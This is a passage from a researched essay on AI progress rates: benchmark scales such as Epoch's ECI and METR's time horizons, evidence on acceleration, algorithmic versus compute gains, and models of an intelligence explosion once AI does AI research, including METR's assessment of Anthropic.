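A small calculation shows why a long tail could act as a brake. Suppose that work consists of a million skills, and that people use the most common one twice as often as the next, three times as often as the one after that, and so on. If developers build one environment for each skill and start with the most common, the first *m* environments cover

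(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

of all the work.

| Environments | Share of work covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

A thousand environments are enough for half the work, but each further 16 percentage points requires ten times as many. Early progress would be fast and need few environments, and then AI would improve ever more slowly, even though no one had run out of ideas.

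The calculation assumes that practising one skill doesn't help with any other. If each environment also taught nine of the next most common skills, 10,000 environments would cover 84% of the work instead of 68%, and 100,000 would cover all of it. So the dispute is about how much models generalise beyond what they have practised. The mathematical results suggest they can generalise a lot within a field where computers can check the answers. The Remote Labor Index suggests that progress extends to work that only people can judge, although developers may have trained their models on similar projects.

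Rogers is suspicious of test results for this reason. She points out that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when it reported an impressive score. Such access can't explain proofs of open problems, but her suspicion is a good reason to try AI on work that no developer has prepared it for.

The research group Epoch AI did this in November 2026 with tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it reports that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against the employee standard, although the two score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their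 first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

These results are the best recent support for the weak form. You would expect a 17-point gap between models with similar benchmark scores if some of their ability were specific to the kinds of task in the benchmarks. The weaknesses are also in judgement, where it is hard to specify exactly what a training environment should reward. But Epoch tested only its own kind of work, and the employee standard is demanding. The best model's average of 82% also doesn't look much like a stall, since it means the model did most of what Epoch asks of a professional researcher.

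Gusev and Bernal Neira warn more generally that when researchers find a model can't do something, the finding applies only to that model at that time. Since 2019, later models have often overcome such limitations within months. The weak form predicts that some weaknesses will persist through many generations of models, however much data and computation developers add. Models' poor judgement of their own work is a reasonable candidate, and Epoch can test this by giving the same tasks to the models of 2027 and 2028.

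## How fast AI has improved, and on what scale

Epoch AI and METR both publish well-known charts of AI progress. The best models have improved along a straight line since late 2024 on Epoch's chart, but exponentially over much the same period on METR's. Epoch's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many tests, or benchmarks. METR's scale, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human.

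The table's ECI scores come from Epoch AI, and its time horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Lewis (2026), *General capability*.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4.9 hours |
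| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

Gregory Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same thing with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability in equal units. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but test scores don't work this way. If you get six answers out of ten right and I get four, you are probably better at maths than I am, but it doesn't follow that you are 50% better.

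Measuring percentage growth, which Kurzweil and his critics disagree about, also requires a scale with a true zero, and the ECI has none. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. A gain of 14 points is 9% of 150, but the same improvement would be a different percentage on the old scale.

The time horizon does have a true zero, but Lewis thinks that equating it with capability leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, and Opus 4.5 has one of 293. The 426-minute increase would then be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The result depends partly on the success rate. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the same step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress.

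If Lewis is right, the straight line on Epoch's chart is not evidence for the complexity brake, and the exponential on METR's chart is not evidence for the law of accelerating returns. Forecasters can still use either chart to estimate when models will reach a given level of capability, because each point on one scale corresponds to a point on the other.

Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year (2^(12/7)). For models released since 2024, the doubling time has been closer to three or four months. Doubling every 105 days is about 11-fold growth a year (2^(365/105)).

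A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings from the February 2026 horizon of 12 hours, and one working year (2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, models would reach these lengths in March 2027 and March 2028. If it doubles every seven months, they would reach them in spring 2028 and spring 2030. Neither chart shows which of these horizons, if any, corresponds to human-level AI.

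### How Epoch AI and METR build their scales

Epoch needs a combined index because a single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score close to 0% on a hard test and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one, so neither test can rank them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, solved this by assuming that every score follows one formula:

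score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's discrimination, which determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

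A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. The index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to put all models on one scale. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

The size of each step depends on the formula. With σ, the step from 27% to 50% equals the step from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line in place of σ, and Lewis points out that it fitted the scores equally well. On the straight line, the second step is two thirds as large as the first.

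Lewis also mentions that Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that their index made the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 about twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many people had been more impressed by the earlier advance. Sparse data on GPT-3 may explain this, or the index may not match what people mean by capability.

METR starts with tasks instead of benchmarks. Its original collection had 170, mostly in software, and ranged from actions that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks and then fitted this formula to each model's successes and failures:

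probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of one hour, the model completes half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

This is Epoch's formula with ln *h* replacing capability and ln *t* replacing difficulty. If ln *h* rises linearly, *h* grows exponentially. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes. A model that goes from completing 40% of the tasks to 70% would therefore lengthen its horizon about 32-fold.

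That relationship might reflect something about people more than about AI. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and psychologists have found a similar pattern in how long people take over test questions. A child may take a minute over a multiplication that an adult does in a second, and the adult may need weeks for an exam question that a doctoral student answers in an hour. Yet we would hesitate to say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths.

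On the other hand, employers pay for time. If AI can take over tasks twice as long, that might matter to them about twice as much, whatever it means for intelligence. But so far, time horizons have been only loosely related to useful work. Lewis notes that while horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's own studies of software developers found effects on speed ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

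METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. According to Lee, METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the collection. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated "at least" 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to the most METR could measure without new tasks.

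### Has progress accelerated?

The shape of a single curve depends on its scale, so a change of pace that appears on several scales at the same time would be better evidence than a change on one. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* looked for such a change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

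Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is the measure, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt |
| Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models | y = a + bt, with a different a and b for each group |
| Straight line with at most one break | y = a + bt, with a new slope after the break |
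| Logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1 family was the first. For METR's measure, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows double-exponentially.

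A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch tested how well each curve predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted all the later ones. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time and refitting the curves. It mainly compared prediction errors up to six months ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-breaking models or only the main releases of three large companies, and removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

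Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine exactly how progress was accelerating.

Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained them. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

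Epoch's test is good evidence against one steady trend since 2023, but it makes the change look more predictable than it was. Nobody could have drawn a trend line for reasoning models in June 2024, because the first one came out that September. Reasoning models broke a trend that forecasters had been extrapolating, as AlphaFold did in protein research.

Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and reasoning, just as companies began to train models for these skills. He calculates that benchmarks released since then have about 1.5 times as much discrimination as older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more. Epoch's formula is meant to correct for this, but it can only do so if scores on every benchmark follow the same curve.

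METR's tasks may have a similar divide. The shortest quarter are single actions, while most of the others require many steps in a row. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises the share of ten-step tasks it completes from 35% to 60%. Progress on the time horizon sped up at about the time models had mastered the single actions and moved on to the longer tasks.

Lewis gives an odd example of what can happen when METR fits one curve to both kinds of task. If you change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its time horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

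He admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, since benchmarks could have become more discriminating while models also improved faster. But Epoch's scores give his suspicion some support. Models without reasoning gained only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, released in May 2024, then nearly nine points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5. Since models without reasoning also sped up, the invention of reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The scores' margins of error are several points wide, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

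Epoch's later data, from September 2026, show a gain of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 points for the best models without reasoning. The faster trend has stayed close to a straight line since it began. The highest score is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released by mid-August beat it, although the trend line had reached 164.5 by then. Gaps of this size are normal. For example, the record rose by only 0.3 points between August and November 2025, then jumped by nearly three.

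All three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. Naam presents evidence for this from inside OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete there 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. He finds AI's real abilities impressive but far below these forecasts.

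### The S-curve hypothesis

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues thought that the time horizon might already be levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the most advanced of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future.

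The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This gap is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted the horizon's logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts the same at any horizon. Measured in time, it is 48 seconds for a four-minute horizon and 36 minutes for a three-hour one. Squaring makes the second error count about 2,000 times as much as the first, so the last few models almost completely determine which curve has the lower error.

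The S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. They acknowledge this weakness and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a reliable forecast.

They also proposed a reason why progress should slow. In their model, a time horizon is the product of two technologies:

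h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

*B* is the quality of the base model, which learns to predict text, and *R* is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. Both qualities follow S-curves over time. As base models level off, improvements in reasoning keep the product growing for a while. Ge and colleagues estimated that base models had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until early July 2026 and then flattened.

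Their theorem covers a simpler product of *k* S-curves, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

f grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection point. Between the first and last inflection points, it is roughly exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²), which still rises but by a smaller and smaller percentage. After the last, it stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

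This is because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each S-curve adds about 1 to that sum before its inflection point and about 0 well after it. With three curves, f first grows about 20-fold per unit of time (e³), then 7.4-fold (e²), then 2.7-fold (e), and then hardly at all.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of what Ge and colleagues want to show. If every factor has a ceiling and no new factor appears, the product must have a ceiling too, but growth can continue if researchers keep adding factors, as Kurzweil expects. Growth also never speeds up in the theorem's version, so that version can't reproduce the acceleration that Epoch found. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can, because reasoning enters it partway through. They conclude that the main question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come,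 and that they can't answer it with their equations.

Later measurements contradict the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point and had a horizon of about three hours, so a curve that passes through it must have a ceiling below about six hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, though its margin of error reaches down to five. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or more, far above that ceiling.

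The two-part model is harder to test, because METR began to run out of difficult tasks just before the predicted slowdown. Other evidence mostly points to continued growth. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes rapid improvement in the skills that matter for AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

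The best check on the claim that base models had levelled off comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In this November 2026 publication, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss, or prediction error, of the company's base models on text they had not seen before. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

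Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out almost three years later. Base models improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. One OpenAI model reached about 0.76, or 47%, and began to solve major open problems in mathematics. Ge and colleagues were therefore probably right that reasoning drove most of the progress between 2023 and 2025, but the plateau in base models ended within months of their forecast.

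The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is uncertain. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Loss also has a scale problem, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If the lowest possible loss is 0.6, going from 0.9 to 0.75 removes half of the avoidable error, and so does going from 0.75 to 0.675. If a company halved its avoidable error every year, its loss curve would flatten, and an observer could easily mistake this for a slowdown. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the limit.

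### More computation or better algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The following figures come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and the capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

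| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models predict text almost equally well. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 must therefore have come from what OpenAI did after training the base model.

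To compare algorithmic improvements with growth in computing power, researchers measure how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same result. If reaching a level of performance took 10²⁵ operations one year and 10²⁴ the next, algorithms became ten times as efficient. Effective compute is this efficiency gain multiplied by the computation a developer actually uses.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their 2025 study, which uses the capability index, found a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

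The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measures how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less computation, including training after the base model. Its method gives very high figures when the first model to reach a level of performance was inefficient. Critics cite Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 as examples, because their makers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of computation to compensate for weaker methods. The sixfold estimate is probably a better guide to progress at the frontier.

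If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year and developers also use four times as much computation each year, algorithms account for ln a/(ln a + ln 4) of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% |
| 16-fold | 64-fold | 67% |
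| 60-fold | 240-fold | 75% |

This division assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit often depends on a model's size. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed individual innovations from small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and other published innovations explained less than a further tenfold gain.

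Gundlach and colleagues found most of the remaining gain by comparing transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with the older networks they replaced. The advantage of transformers grew as both types used more computation. In total, the researchers could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. Algorithmic progress at the frontier over those years therefore came much less from a steady stream of small improvements than an average of threefold a year suggests.

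It is also hard to say how much of the progress is due to algorithms, because an algorithm's advantage can depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new method is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts the method and also moves from the smaller scale to the larger one increases effective compute 400,000-fold. The algorithm contributes a factor of 4 and computation a factor of 100,000 if the algorithm's advantage is measured at the larger scale, but 1.1 and about 364,000 if it is measured at the smaller one.

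Kaplan nevertheless concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so those Claude models used less than five times as much computation. If training runs had grown fourfold every year, the models would have used about 64 times as much after three years.

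This is strong evidence that better methods produced most of the improvement in these models, though no one can state the exact share. Better methods may account for less of the improvement at other companies. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, believes that his company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

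If algorithms matter this much, the falling price of computing explains less of AI's recent progress than Kurzweil would have expected, and more of it comes from research, where Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to act. The two sources of progress are still hard to separate, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A count of the operations in a final training run leaves out the computation used in the experiments that made the run efficient.

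## What happens when AI does the research

Allen and Greaves assumed that humans make scientific discoveries, so science must slow down when a subject strains human minds. Their complexity brake depends on human limits, such as how many people can become researchers and how long each needs to learn the subject. These limits would largely not apply to AI that could do research, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for.

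The research production function shows what would follow. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many researchers a fixed stock of chips can replace. When *A* doubles, the company has twice as many artificial researchers. If they do all the research, effort is proportional to *A*. Putting R = cA into dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β) gives

dA/dt = δc^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δc^λ · A^(λ−β)

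Each doubling of *A* supplies more researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the remaining improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, exceed 1. A doubling of cumulative effort then more than doubles *A*, which provides more than enough research effort for the next doubling.

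Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings multiply *A* about a thousandfold.

| β | r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times the one before | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | Always the same | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | Twice the one before | 1,023 years |

With a β of 0.5, growth is hyperbolic and *A* would reach infinity after 3.4 years, while with a β of 2, *A* grows linearly. Yet a β of 0.5 would still slow down a fixed team of human researchers, whose progress would grow only with the square of time. So ruling out an explosion once AI does the research requires showing that the brake is strong enough, not just that it exists.

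Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, in which the company gets more researchers of the same ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Are better minds disproportionately hard to design?

Ramez Naam doubts that AI would quickly design smarter successors. In a 2014 essay, he calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rose with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

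That figure can't be right, since the AI could at least copy itself. It also doesn't follow from the square law. If a team at level 1 can build an AI at level 2, that AI can solve a design problem twice as hard as the team can, so it could build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, at level 2.8. If every AI started from scratch with the same amount of time, the next levels would be 3.4 and 3.7, and the series would never pass 4. If each AI instead builds on earlier work, the square law means that β is 2, and intelligence rises in a straight line. Naam's conclusion that there would be no explosion still holds.

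The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such arguments describe how fast difficulty grows but leave out how hard the task is to begin with. An AI could also use more hardware, or settle for approximate solutions where exact ones require too much computation. A small lead in intelligence can also bring a large practical advantage, as it does in a competitive game.

Branwen is right that diminishing returns don't guarantee a harmless result, because AI could far exceed human ability before they mattered much. But he doesn't show that progress would accelerate, and under Naam's square law it wouldn't. Naam had no measurements to support the square law either, so resolving the dispute depends on estimates of *r*.

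Tadepalli compares his own estimate for language models with earlier ones for several kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

His figure is based on the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance, because this determines how many artificial researchers a company can afford. He estimates that the efficiency of running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research effort, measured by the staff of AI companies, grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07.

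With an *r* of 1.07, an explosion would accelerate only slowly at first. If λ = 1 and the first doubling took a year, each later doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before, and ten doublings would take 8.2 years instead of ten. The estimate of *r* is also very uncertain, because the four measurements of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. In his simulations, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model.

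### Work left to people

In the simple feedback model, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

So he divides research into many tasks, all of which somebody has to do. AI can do a share α of them, and people do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

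L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where *L* is the number of human researchers and σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, it doesn't help at all. Tadepalli mainly uses a value of 0.61, taken from a model of the wider economy.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, σ = 0 | Most research possible, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the human-only level | 6 times |
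| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can give each remaining task ten times as much attention. If σ is 0, this is the company's only gain. The table also shows how much the gain depends on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

Expanding the range of tasks AI can do doesn't help much unless AI also becomes more efficient. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. Even if the AI can do every task, the company's research capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 people, because the same chips have to be divided among all the tasks. An explosion therefore requires both the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency to grow fast enough, since rapid growth in one can't make up for slow growth in the other.

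There is no list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that the mix of task lengths matches METR's collection. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. Even after attributing only 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to increased computation, he estimates returns for capability of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

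This is probably too high. At the doubling time he uses, 131 days, AI would take over about 92% of the remaining human work every year. But a task's length is a poor guide to whether it needs judgement, and METR's tasks come with clear goals. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing which goals to pursue. Deciding what to try next may take a researcher only ten minutes, yet it may be the last part of research that AI does well.

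Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Efficiency grew fast enough for an explosion in 56% of them, and capability did in 85%. Both did in 49%, and an explosion occurred in those simulations, but he warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, though that would change if time horizons overstate capability as much as they seem to.

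His model also leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough in research judgement could set off an explosion. In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task.

### Experiments need chips and time

Tadepalli counts the chips that run artificial researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. This is a serious omission, because a researcher with an idea for training a better model usually has to train some models to find out whether it works. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites a rough formula from the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt:

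speed of research = labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

A hundredfold increase in labour with the same computation would speed up research only about 13-fold. In the feedback model, effort would then grow with A^0.55, so acceleration would require 0.55λ to exceed β, which raises the threshold for *r* from 1 to 1.8. Of the central estimates above, only the one for language models (1.89) would exceed this threshold, by a small margin.

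The exponents are guesses, and the threshold could be lower. Better algorithms might reduce the computation needed for experiments as well as for running artificial researchers. Companies also keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that computation triples each year, which by the same formula speeds up research 1.6-fold every year even without artificial researchers. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how easily labour can replace computation in AI research range from not at all to quite easily.

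Experiments also take time. In the feedback equation, every improvement helps with research immediately, but a company has to finish a new model before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time". He compares the process to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the noise gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

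Suppose dA/dt = A², with *A* starting at 1 and time in years. If improvements feed back continuously, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If each round of improvement takes a year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Ord proves that *A* can reach infinity only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for them to fit.

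In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how progress could speed up if AI took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 3.75 years in total, but after that speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year.

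Ord thinks such a floor is likely. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a base model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. He therefore expects growth in any explosion to speed up as AI replaces human labour, settle into a fast exponential once the generation time stops falling, and level off as *A* approaches some limit.

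On this account, Kurzweil's rejection of a mathematical singularity seems more plausible than the simple feedback model would suggest. Ord found that in 2003 Kurzweil proposed dA/dt = kA · log A, which gives double-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. But whether growth is hyperbolic may matter little in practice. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

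### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on staff numbers, training computation, algorithmic efficiency and spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

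METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Team members disagreed somewhat, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

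Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three of them, which finished training between July and October.

METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. Because the ECI's units are arbitrary, a slope 1.9 times as steep doesn't mean intelligence grows 1.9 times as fast. METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

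METR is confident that growth in training computation did not speed up enough to explain the change. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though with a great deal of uncertainty. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share has grown over time.

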